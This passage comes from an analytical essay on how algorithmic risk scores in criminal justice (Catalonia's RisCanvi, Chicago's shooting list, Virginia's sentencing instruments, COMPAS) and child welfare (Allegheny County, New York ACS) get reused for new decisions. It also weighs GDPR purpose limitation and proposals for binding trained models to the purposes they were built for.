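A flag from the current model therefore raises a person's estimated chance of return from 29% to about 55%, which could justify extra help before release. If the flag were used to keep people in prison, almost half of those held would not have returned. The absence of a flag is even less informative, because about 27% of unflagged people also returned.

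Singh and Castillo mainly asked whether equally good models would give the same person different results. They found 78 models with similar accuracy but quite different formulas. Any two models gave the same result for 91% of people on average, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70%. Results mostly differed for people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo argue that prisoners should get the benefit of the doubt in these cases because the assessments can be used punitively, and they compare this to the legal principle of ruling for the defendant when in doubt.

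This is a sensible rule for choosing among the new models. It wrongly flags 28% of the people who don't return, compared with an average of 43% for the single models fitted first. But the table shows a problem if Catalonia adopts it while prosecutors go on quoting scores. The new policy finds over four times as many of the people who return, which is valuable for planning support, but it also produces about five times as many false positives. Prosecutors could quote a flag in nearly five times as many cases, and the flags would be slightly less reliable. The model would be much better by the usual measures, but it could do more harm when prosecutors use it.

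The paper tested only predictions, and it calls for research on whether staff who use the scores make better decisions. Staff can correct the scores, but their judgement is not fully independent of the model. A prison psychologist told Ara that staff rely mainly on RisCanvi when preparing their joint report before a high-risk release. Scores may also be missing or out of date. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or the last one had passed its six-month limit.

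### Chicago's list of people likely to be shot

Chicago police used a score, the Strategic Subject List, that was meant to prevent people from being killed. The first version, in 2013, named 426 people whom the department considered most at risk of gun violence. The department used arrest records to find people who had been arrested alongside someone later murdered, or alongside an associate of that person. It sent the names to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action. Officers could visit people at home, warn them about the legal consequences of violence and offer social services.

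Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared people on the list with people who were not on it, matching them on characteristics such as criminal history and links to murder victims. They also looked for a change in the city's homicide trend, interviewed police leaders and observed management meetings.

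Being on the list did not measurably change a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the list had no apparent effect on the city's homicide trend. But people on the list were about 2.9 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened.

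Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment, because the police may have known something about the people on the list that wasn't in the records. Some of the extra arrests may also have been of people who had shot someone. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a programme that was protecting people on the list. And a person's risk of being murdered, estimated from their associates, is poor evidence that they fired a gun in a particular case.

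Only three of the city's 405 murder victims over roughly the next year were among the 426 people on the list. That is 0.7% of the people listed, nearly 50 times the rate for Chicago as a whole. A 0.7% chance of being killed within a year is a good reason to offer someone help, but more than 99% of the people on the list were not murdered.

Later versions covered many more people, and by 2017 the city had published scores for nearly 400,000. Each score estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting as either the victim or the offender. It did not show whether the person might need protection as a likely victim or investigation as a likely offender. If officers used the scores to make more arrests for shootings, those arrests would make the scores look more accurate.

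The city's inspector general reviewed the programme in January 2020, after the police had stopped using it. The review found that the scores were unreliable, that officers had not been properly trained to use them, and that the department had too little control over access inside and outside the force. It also warned that the models could lead to people facing consequences for arrests that never resulted in a conviction. The inspector general did not measure how many people had suffered because of their scores.

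### Virginia's scores for leniency and for longer terms

Virginia's sentencing commission built separate instruments for two sentencing decisions. The first came out of a 1994 reform that abolished parole, in which lawmakers asked the commission to find a way to divert a quarter of the lowest-risk property and drug offenders from prison. It has been used statewide since 2002 and applies to people for whom the sentencing guidelines already recommend incarceration. A low score adds a recommendation for an alternative, such as probation or treatment, while a high score leaves the original recommendation unchanged.

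The state worries here about false negatives, people who score low and then reoffend. A false positive is someone who scores too high for a leniency recommendation but would not have reoffended, and who is, at least on paper, no worse off than under the guidelines alone. When the commission wanted to divert more people in 2004, it studied reoffending by score before raising the cut-off for leniency from 35 points to 38.

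The second instrument, introduced in 2001, covers sex offenders and works in the opposite direction. A high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on the number of points, so a range that ended at ten years can now end at 15, 20 or 40. The commission based the instrument on rearrests for sex offences and other crimes against people. Someone who scores high but would not have reoffended could therefore spend decades longer in prison. Judges do not have to use the longer range, but a sentence that would once have needed a special explanation now counts as following the guidelines.

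Judges used the leniency instrument less than its designers had hoped. Brandon Garrett, Alexander Jakubow and John Monahan found that only about 42% of the low-risk drug and property offenders they studied received an alternative sentence, and that the rate varied widely among courts.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that when judges used risk scores in felony sentencing, defendants with lower scores got shorter sentences and those with higher scores got longer ones. These changes did not clearly reduce reoffending, partly because judges continued to treat young defendants leniently. Young people have higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often consider them less to blame. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

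High scorers received longer sentences even though the leniency instrument had no rule telling judges to punish them more. If judges read a high score as a warning, they used the instrument to justify harsher punishment while its official purpose stayed the same. This is harder to prevent than an agency's decision to use a score in a new way, because judges need the score to do what the state intended. Virginia could reduce the problem by telling judges only when someone qualifies for an alternative, without showing the points. Judges would still know that everyone else in the eligible group had scored too high.

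Even this incomplete separation is better than Wisconsin's use of one set of bars for treatment, supervision and sentencing, because Virginia's commission had to decide which offenders, outcome and threshold were relevant to each action. But a rearrest rate can show only that a group is dangerous, not that imprisoning someone for 40 years instead of ten does enough good to justify the longer term.

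### The case for using the scores anyway

The best defence of reuse is that judges predict risk whether or not they have a score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that decisions about treatment and the length of supervision have often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice. Some laws require a prediction. Under Spain's prison law, a final report on a prisoner must include a "probability judgment" about future behaviour. Without a tested score, the judge's own prediction would still influence the sentence, but it would have no published error rate and the defendant might never learn what it was.

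There is good evidence that a model can predict better than judges. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate pretrial release decisions. Following their model's ranking could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without more missed court dates. But they trained the model for that decision and outcome, and because they only simulated its use, no judge could ignore the ranking or use it for something else.

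The results for tools in actual use are less impressive. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that volunteers recruited online, given a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In later experiments, algorithms did better than people who had more information to weigh and were not told after each case whether they had been right. In Catalonia, Castillo told El País (2021) that RisCanvi had an AUC of about 0.7 and that people given the same 43 items did roughly as well. He thought the tool's strength lay more in the choice of items than in the calculation. If he is right, a judge could get much of the benefit from a structured checklist, without a single number that a prosecutor could take from the file.

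Anyone defending the reuse of a score in sentencing would have to show that judges who saw it imprisoned fewer people for the same amount of later crime, or prevented more crime with the same number of people in prison. Comparing predictions is not enough, because it leaves out what judges do with them. The comparison would also have to count the harm to people imprisoned because of a wrong score, and test the score as courts use it, including cases in which someone quotes it without the staff's correction. Virginia's experience comes closest to such a test, and it gives little support for reusing scores this way.

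Better results would not answer every objection, because a sentence partly reflects what someone deserves for a crime already committed, and a forecast has no bearing on that. The defence of using scores is therefore strongest where the law already makes future risk the main question, as in parole, and where the score can only make the outcome milder, and it is weakest where the score is used to add years to a sentence.

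COMPAS did not have this kind of evidence when Loomis's case reached the court. The opinion cites a New York study that found the COMPAS recidivism scale satisfactory, but the study tested the version used in probation. In California, a 2007 review found little evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending, while a 2010 study found that the general scale reached the conventional standard for accuracy and the violence scale did not. These studies tested how well the scores predicted reoffending, and none compared the sentences of judges who had seen the scores with those of judges who had not.

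## Child-welfare scores and the limits placed on their use

In Wisconsin, the judge sees the COMPAS score along with written warnings about how to use it. Some child-welfare agencies in the United States have tried a stricter limit, keeping their own scores from the people who decide whether to take a child from its parents. The best-known example is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

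### Allegheny County's hotline score

State law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges child abuse. For other reports, most of which allege neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. The investigator visits the home and talks to people such as teachers and relatives. The county may then close the matter, arrange services or ask a court to remove the child.

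Since August 2016, screeners have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes its second version. The model uses county records about everyone named in the report, including jail, juvenile probation, mental health and earlier child-welfare records. It estimates each child's chance of a court-ordered removal from home within two years and converts this to a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household.

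Each point on the scale covers 5% of the children in the data used to test the model. A score of 20 therefore puts a child in the top 5%, but courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union.

The first version also predicted whether someone would report the same child again. The developers dropped this outcome, partly because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute and partly because the outcome overrepresented Black children. The second version had an AUC of 0.76. The developers had reported 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but later found that this was too high because some siblings were split between the training and test data.

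If the score is 18 to 20, the highest range, and there is a child under 16 in the household, Allegheny County's software hides the number, displays "high-risk protocol" and sets the decision to investigate, according to an April 2024 brief from the county's Department of Human Services. About a quarter of all reports met a similar rule in 2019. The county has called this a "mandatory screen in", but supervisors can override it and, according to the brief, regularly do. An early study found that they overrode about one in four. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software sets the decision to no investigation.

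### Why a forecast of removal can't justify a removal

Because the model was trained on past removals, its forecast partly reflects officials' habits. It can still help a screener judge whether a report resembles earlier ones that turned out to be serious. Using the forecast as a reason to remove a child would be circular, because the court would be removing the child on the grounds that courts have usually removed similar children.

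Suppose 10% of the children in each of two groups are in serious danger, but courts have been removing 10% of the first group and 15% of the second. A model that accurately predicts removal would give the second group higher scores. If courts treated those scores as evidence of danger, they would remove even more of the second group's children, and a model refitted to the new records would predict a wider gap.

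The hotline has a weaker version of this problem. Investigating a family makes officials more likely to find grounds for removal, so acting on a high score can help cause the removal it predicts. The auditors writing for the ACLU call this a feedback loop and say it makes the tool's accuracy hard to define.

The developers similarly worried that the model might predict how the child-welfare system responds rather than how much danger a child is in. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore compared the scores with hospital records, which child-welfare staff don't control. The table gives the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report, relative to the odds after other reports. It includes cancer as a check, because a score that measures the risk of maltreatment shouldn't predict cancer.

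| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the score reflects more than official habits. But the developers' conclusion that it identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries is too strong. The cancer figure for all children together could be due to chance, but the figure for non-Black children is unlikely to be, and it is higher than that group's figure for injuries from abuse. The score may partly reflect poor health or how often a family uses the hospital. Its links with injury are also weakest for Black children.

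The county guards against circular use mainly by restricting who sees the score. In the 2024 brief, the Department of Human Services states that no investigator or caseworker sees it after the decision to investigate. Screeners also work in a central office, while investigators work in regional ones.

The county has described this limit differently over time. In an earlier version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services stated that the score "is not shared beyond call screening" and plays no part in investigative decisions. The current version omits this statement and describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". It also lists more decisions that the score supports: whether to open an investigation, provide services or referrals, or offer less intrusive help.

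The shorter web page doesn't show that the county has changed who sees the score. But "harm" is a misleading name for the predicted outcome, which is a child's removal from home. The name could lead someone to think the score is exactly the evidence a court needs when deciding whether to remove a child, though a prediction of removal would be poor evidence for removal.

### Racial disparities before and after the tool

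About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) uses more than 100,000 reports made between 2010 and 2019 to examine whether the tool reduced or increased such disparities.

They first measured how much more often the county investigated reports about Black children than about white children, then compared this gap before and after August 2016. For removals, they also had a control group, the abuse reports that the county must investigate whatever the score. They subtracted the change in the racial gap among those reports from the change among the reports the tool could affect.

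| Outcome | Black–white gap before the tool | Reduction after it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, all reports | 10.9 percentage points | 3.3 points (31%) |
| Investigated, comparing similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points (48%) |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points (65%) |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points (48%) |

The gap narrowed most among reports with the top scores, where the software sets the decision to investigate by default. This suggests that the default mattered at least as much as the score. The gap stayed narrower among these reports, but across all reports it fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned.

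The results for investigations depend on no other change around 2016 having affected Black and white families differently, because abuse reports would have been investigated anyway and so couldn't serve as a control. The removal result has a control group but is less statistically certain. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. In its 2024 brief, the county cites larger reductions from a 2023 draft of the study: 83% for investigations of the highest-risk reports and 73% for removals.

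Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer false positives and false negatives for both groups. But they judged each decision by whether officials later removed the child, so this finding is circular in the same way as the score. The fall in the racial gap doesn't depend on that measure.

In the audit published by the ACLU, the auditors used the county's data from 2010 to 2014 to calculate that the high-risk rule would label 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Both this finding and that of Rittenhouse and colleagues can be true, because the auditors compared the labels that the tool would give to two groups of families, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it. A tool that labels two groups unequally can still narrow the gap in decisions if people working without it would produce a wider one.

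The audit's most important point about the score's use is that the developers tested the model on individual children, but screeners get one score for the whole family. The auditors imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings score 10 and 18. The county would label the whole family high risk because of the eldest child's score, although the report was about the youngest. The accuracy figures for individual children don't show how often such a label is right.

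The auditors also refitted the model without juvenile probation records. This lowered its AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737 but reduced the share of families with such records that it labelled high risk by more than 10%, so keeping the records was mostly a decision about which families to treat as suspicious.

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. The county had issued replies to the writer Virginia Eubanks in 2018 and to the Associated Press in 2022, objecting to what it called inaccuracies in their work. In the 2024 brief, the county's general defence is that people should compare the tool with the screeners' earlier decisions, not with an ideal. That is a fair answer to the claim that the tool increased racial disparities, but it doesn't address the mismatch between testing children and labelling households.

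### How caseworkers treat the number

Keeping a score from investigators matters more if people tend to follow scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score. Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. Teams that could see the score looked at it after discussing each report.

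Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another considered such scores useless because the team had to choose between investigating and not investigating. They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but mostly to confirm their own judgment. When a score conflicted with that judgment, they usually dismissed it, saying that the model relied too much on a family's history or couldn't account for the details of the new report. For example, one team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19.

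Only two decisions changed because of a high score, both towards more scrutiny. In one, the team had planned to take no action on an ambiguous report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score".

The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. With so few reports, a statistical test that finds no link between scores and decisions can't rule out a modest one. Even so, the transcripts record what people said while deciding, and they suggest that caseworkers with time to form their own view first are hard to sway. Under Allegheny's default, by contrast, a supervisor who disagrees with a top score has to take an extra step and give a reason in writing. According to interviews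 cited in the county's 2024 brief, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

### New York's unannounced reviews

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) also hides its scores from investigators, but it has been much less open with the public. Since 2018, it has used a model to choose which open investigations a quality-assurance team reviews. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* describes internal documents about a version with 279 variables, based on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, a caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. The team could review 200 to 300 cases a month.

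ACS has since retrained the model on investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, according to the city's yearly disclosure, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The model now predicts whether ACS will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next two years. The team reviews about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year.

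According to the city's disclosure, the review team looks for gaps in caseworkers' required work and asks the field office to fix them, and the score has no role in decisions about services or interventions. But an ACS spokesperson told The Markup that reviewers can direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, refer the family to services, or consult clinical experts and the agency's family-court lawyers. The score doesn't determine which of these steps reviewers choose, but a family selected for review because of its score is more likely to face them.

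The agency's own technical audit found that, because severe harm is rare, the model's predictions about these cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". At 200 to 300 reviews a month, the model would wrongly pick more than 100 families' cases each month. By the break-even rule, this accuracy can still be good enough for deciding which files to read, but it would not be good enough for bringing in lawyers unless the reviewers first found something in the file that justified it. The audit also found that the training data probably contained some bias, but that the model predicted harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one.

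ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model has flagged a case. It has good reason not to tell caseworkers, who might otherwise interpret the family's behaviour in light of the score. But a parent's lawyer who doesn't know about the flag can't ask whether a wrong prediction led to an extra interview. Hiding the score also protects families only partly, because anyone who knows how ACS picks cases for review can infer that a reviewed family ranked near the top.

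The spokesperson said that ACS had not studied how the extra review affects cases, including whether more children are removed, and that it wasn't feasible to design an experiment to find out. The claim about feasibility is hard to accept, because other counties have run similar experiments. Douglas County randomly assigned its teams to see or not see a score, and *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. ACS could give the extra review to a random half of the cases just below its usual cut-off and compare their outcomes with those of the other half.

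### From one model to six

ACS now reports six algorithmic tools.

| First used | What the tool predicts | What ACS uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within two years | Choosing investigations for quality review |
| September 2021 | Repeat maltreatment, from the start of preventive services | Grouping service providers for fair comparison |
| April 2023 | A family's application for a homeless shelter | Helping to allocate 100 housing vouchers |
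| July 2024 | The number of cases in each area | Assigning staff to boroughs |
| January 2025 | Repeat maltreatment, towards the end of services | Finding low-risk families who have been in services for a long time |
| February 2025 | Repeat maltreatment, about 100 days into services | Choosing which planning meetings get extra staff attention |

In a critical 2026 article, Defector calls this a suite of surveillance with little public oversight. ACS answers that the tools only help staff decide which cases to look at first. The table partly supports both views. The caseload forecast doesn't score families, and a housing voucher is a real benefit. But three tools predict repeat maltreatment, and ACS uses them to compare providers, find families who may no longer need services, and pick out others for closer attention.

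ACS's use of the three predictions only partly fits the definition of repurposing. ACS makes them at different points in a case, and the city's disclosure lists separate training data for the provider scorecard. The agency also retrained the severe-harm model when extending it to families on a separate track called CARES. This is better than passing an old score to a new user. But the disclosure covers only how ACS trained and tested the predictions. It doesn't report what happened to the families, so it's unclear whether each new action does any good.

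### When support becomes surveillance

Preventive services, such as counselling and parenting classes, are meant to keep families together. Washington (2025), in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, interviewed 13 Black parents in New York and found that they often experienced these services as monitoring. One mother said ACS had offered her a choice of preventive services, court-supervised services, or the removal of her child. Caseworkers then assess the family's mental health and coping, and the repeat-maltreatment model uses at least 70 items from these assessments. Only two of the parents knew that ACS used algorithms.

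Interviews with thirteen parents can't show how common this is, and the threat of removal came from the investigation, not from a score. But the interviews do show how accepting help can produce records that an agency later uses to calculate a family's risk.

Allegheny County tried to avoid this with Hello Baby, a voluntary programme for parents of newborns that it launched fully in September 2020. Every family can use basic services such as a telephone helpline. The county offers the families with the greatest needs a social worker and a family specialist, who can help with nappies, transport, a threatened eviction or treatment for addiction until the child is three. The county uses a predictive model to decide which families get this offer first.

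Like the hotline tool, the model predicts removal from the home, but it does so without a report of maltreatment. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) gives an AUC of 0.92 and a positive predictive value of 20% for the top 5% of newborns. The county expected to make the intensive offer to about 650 families a year. If 20% of the predictions are right, about 130 of these families would have a child removed and 520 would not. That is accurate enough for offering nappies and a social worker, which many of the 520 may want anyway, but it would be very weak grounds for an investigation.

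The county therefore promised to use the model only to offer voluntary services. The table sets its safeguards beside the gaps that remain.

| Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Families get a postcard and two weeks to opt out before the county scores them | The county scores anyone who overlooks the postcard |
| Child-welfare staff never see the score | They may guess it if they learn that a family gets the intensive services |
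| Service providers get a list of eligible families without scores | Being on the intensive list still suggests high need |
| Nobody will report a family just for refusing help | Helpers must report any maltreatment they observe |
| The county will not keep the scores on file | It keeps a separate research database of scores permanently |

The county acknowledges several of these gaps. It notes that hospitals and community groups can also refer families to the intensive services, so taking part doesn't prove that a family had a high score. But it would still suggest one unless such referrals are common. The county also expected that about 40% of the families eligible for the intensive services, roughly 260 a year, would already have an open child-welfare case when the baby was born. Their caseworkers could easily learn that they are in the programme.

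The last row of the table comes from two documents published at about the same time. In the FAQ, the county tells parents that it will not keep the information in any form. But Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews* (2020) says the county will keep the databases permanently for research and validation, with access only for analysts. Keeping scores is reasonable if someone is going to evaluate the model. But a later administration could then use them for something else, and parents reading the FAQ would not know about that risk.

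One of the county's two ethics reviewers, Michael Veale, recommended a binding public pledge to stop the system's purposes from expanding. The county commits to this recommendation in its FAQ, but in its direct reply to Veale it says only that a local task force will examine such issues.

Veale also warned that the programme could lead to closer surveillance of the families it selects. The county called this a valid concern and said it was considering leaving preventive services out of its data, but it also cited research that found such surveillance effects trivial. Help from Hello Baby could count against a parent, because the programme can connect parents with mental health treatment, and the ACLU auditors found that a record of such treatment could raise a hotline score by up to three points. If someone later reported the family, three points could move its score from 15, where the screener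 decides freely, to 18, where the default is to investigate.

Critics object to the opt-out design. NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes unnecessary removals, argues that a programme isn't purely voluntary if parents are in it unless they remember to opt out. More precisely, parents can decline the services, but they are scored unless they opt out in time. An opt-in design would be clearer, but it would probably miss some of the isolated families the county most wants to reach.

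### Documented changes and feared ones

Most of the repurposing that critics fear in child welfare has not been documented. Neither the ACLU audit nor the studies of the Allegheny tool report a case in which someone used the hotline score to argue for a removal, or used a Hello Baby score to start an investigation. People can at least check Allegheny's practice against its published rules. The lack of known cases is less reassuring in New York, where a family would have no way to find out that the model had picked its case.

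In October 2019, Allegheny County began recommending no investigation for hotline scores of up to 12 if every child was at least seven. Previously, the score had to be below 10 and every child at least 12. By the definition used here, this change of threshold counts as repurposing. The change is milder for parents, but a mistake can now leave a younger child without an investigation.

Other agencies have used scores closer to the decision to remove a child. In Northampton County, supervisors saw the score during investigations, which increased foster-care placements among the children at highest predicted risk. But scores used at this stage don't always lead to harsher results. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by about 1% across 121 counties. The effect of moving Allegheny's score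 to a later stage is therefore hard to predict, and we can't determine it from the hotline evidence.

### The case from scarce staff

Allegheny's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day and can't read every record about every family. The county says that before screeners had the tool, they dismissed 27% of the highest-risk reports and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Because the county used the model to decide which reports were high risk, these figures show that screeners often disagreed with the model, but not how often the screeners were wrong.

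One argument for Hello Baby is that serious maltreatment is rare. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* that even families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visits have low rates of maltreatment, so a programme that selects families by simple criteria has to serve many of them to prevent one case. In half of the county's cases of death or serious injury from maltreatment, nobody had ever reported the family. An offer to every new parent might help those children, but a hotline score can't, because it is calculated only after a report.

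This argument is strong when an agency has to choose among cases anyway. ACS can review only 3,000 of its 50,000 investigations, and without the model it would have to pick them by some other rule, perhaps the cruder one it used before. The argument doesn't extend to removing a child, because a shortage of reviewers has no bearing on whether the parents have harmed that child.

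## Binding a score to its purpose by law, contract and access

Allegheny County hides its hotline score from investigators under a rule that it wrote and could drop. This is an example of purpose-binding, which limits the decisions for which an agency may use a score. The limit can come from a law, a contract or the design of a computer system. It gives people little protection unless it describes the permitted use precisely and someone outside the agency can enforce it.

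### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The EU's main legal limit on using a score for a new purpose is in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers personal data, including any score attached to a named person. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes.

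An organisation may still use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one, and Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding this. The organisation can skip the test if the person consents, or if a law authorises the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, which can include tax and social security.

Suppose a benefits agency has been using a flag to choose which claims an official reads. It now wants to suspend payments as soon as the flag appears.

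| Factor in Article 6(4) | Changing from file review to suspension | Effect on compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Both concern incorrect payments | Favours it |
| Context, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation | Claimants depend on the agency and would expect a question before losing money | Counts against it |
| Nature of the data, with extra care for sensitive data and criminal records | Income records are less sensitive than health records, but a fraud flag is close to an accusation | Depends on the data |
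| Possible consequences for the person | A wrong flag used to waste an official's time and now costs a family its income | Counts heavily against it |
| Safeguards, such as encryption | Encryption doesn't help someone whose payment has stopped, and the official now reads the file too late | Counts against it |

The change should fail this test, mainly because of its consequences. But the GDPR doesn't weight the factors, and the agency is the first to apply them. The agency could emphasise the close link between the purposes, offer an appeal as a safeguard, and conclude that suspension is compatible. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, object to this self-assessment and call the criteria somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Compatibility test*, notes that companies starting a project usually concentrate on other duties,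 such as finding a legal basis and informing people.

A data protection authority or a court can overrule the agency, but often only after the harm is done. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office over its fraud list, two years after the office stopped using it.

A separate EU directive covers police, prisons and prosecutors, and lets them reuse data for another criminal-justice purpose if the law authorises the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate. A prison's treatment plan and a prosecutor's case against parole both concern how someone serves a sentence, so the directive may do little to stop a prosecutor from quoting a treatment score.

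### When the purpose is "tackling fraud"

An agency has to apply the compatibility test only if its purpose has changed. If it originally stated its purpose as "tackling fraud", reading a file and suspending a payment both fit, so the agency does not have to consider the test's five factors. If it stated its purpose as "choosing claims for an official to read", suspending a payment is plainly a new purpose.

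The child benefit case shows how much a broad purpose can cover. HMRC got the travel data under the Digital Economy Act, a British law that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud. The Act's register entry, *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025), gives the purpose as identifying claimants who had not told HMRC about a change in their residency, and the expected benefits as finding fraud and reducing losses to the public purse. The entry omits the 12-week threshold, the look-back period, the payroll check and the suspension of payments. The pilot and the rollout both fit it, and so would a scheme that only sent letters.

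Under the Act, HMRC had to run a pilot to find out whether the data helped to identify and tackle fraud. A board chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury then approved the wider rollout. But according to the National Audit Office, neither that approval nor HMRC's agreement with the Home Office required HMRC to report later changes to its process. HMRC could therefore drop the payroll check without breaching either, and nobody had to make sure that it rolled out the process it had tested.

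The register entry lists the data sharing as running from 21 July 2025 to 31 December 2030, with a review due on 1 July 2026. HMRC halted its first rollout eight months before that review was due. A fixed date is a poor safeguard when an agency can act on thousands of flags a month.

Britain has since made the compatibility test easier to pass. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats some purposes as automatically compatible, including processing needed to detect or prevent crime. An agency that describes its new use as fraud detection may no longer have to consider the consequences for the people it flags.

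Article 22 of the GDPR does depend on the action, because it restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, although a law can authorise them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency that removes the human check before a suspension could therefore come under Article 22 even if its stated purpose stays the same. It would probably reply, as HMRC did to the National Audit Office, that its staff make every decision.

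### Purpose limits for trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, an ethicist and a legal scholar, argue that the law should limit the purposes for which trained models, as well as personal data, can be used. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to recognise psychiatric illness from recordings of patients' voices. An insurer buys the model and runs it on recorded phone calls from insurance applicants.

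If the hospital has made the recordings and the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't restrict the sale, because neither contains personal data. The GDPR does apply when the insurer scores an applicant, but an applicant who refuses consent may not get insurance. The patients' rights over their own data don't protect applicants either, because the applicants are different people.

Under the proposal, an organisation could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The developer would also have to consider how others might misuse the model, and register it in a public database if any likely reuse was high-risk. A regulator could stop the developer from publishing the model and require "hosted access" instead, in which users send questions to the developer's computers and never receive a copy.

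Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think the law should regulate models before anyone misuses them, because the ability to estimate private facts about almost anybody is already a form of power. They also argue that individuals are badly placed to challenge misuse, since each case may involve little damage and be hard to prove.

A limit like this could have still applied to COMPAS when its use spread from the corrections department to the courtroom. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose. If a benefits model had an equally broad purpose, such as "benefit administration", an agency could still use it first to choose files for review and then to stop payments. The proposal would also not cover simple matching rules such as HMRC's and Robodebt's.

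A common objection to purpose limits is that they block useful work. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) includes several versions of this objection. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued that big data can reach its potential only if organisations reuse data repeatedly. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded that the law would have to abandon purpose limitation. Training a model to detect health problems from recordings made by voice-operated devices is one example of a beneficial reuse.

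Biega and Finck reply that purpose limits still help to manage risk, and that using less data can make a system more robust by removing noise. They cite studies in which adding data improved predictions less and less. The studies are good evidence that organisations can often collect less, but they don't address whether organisations should be free to reuse a finished model. Biega and Finck's explanation of why the law works badly is more relevant. They blame weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance, and a vague purpose makes both problems worse.

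The objection has more force against Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's strictest wording. Allegheny's hotline model screens reports about children using jail and mental health records that officials collected for other purposes. A rule that confined every model to the original purposes of its data could forbid this one whether it protected children or harmed families. Elsewhere in the paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow "compatible" purposes, which avoids this result but brings back the kind of test they consider too weak.

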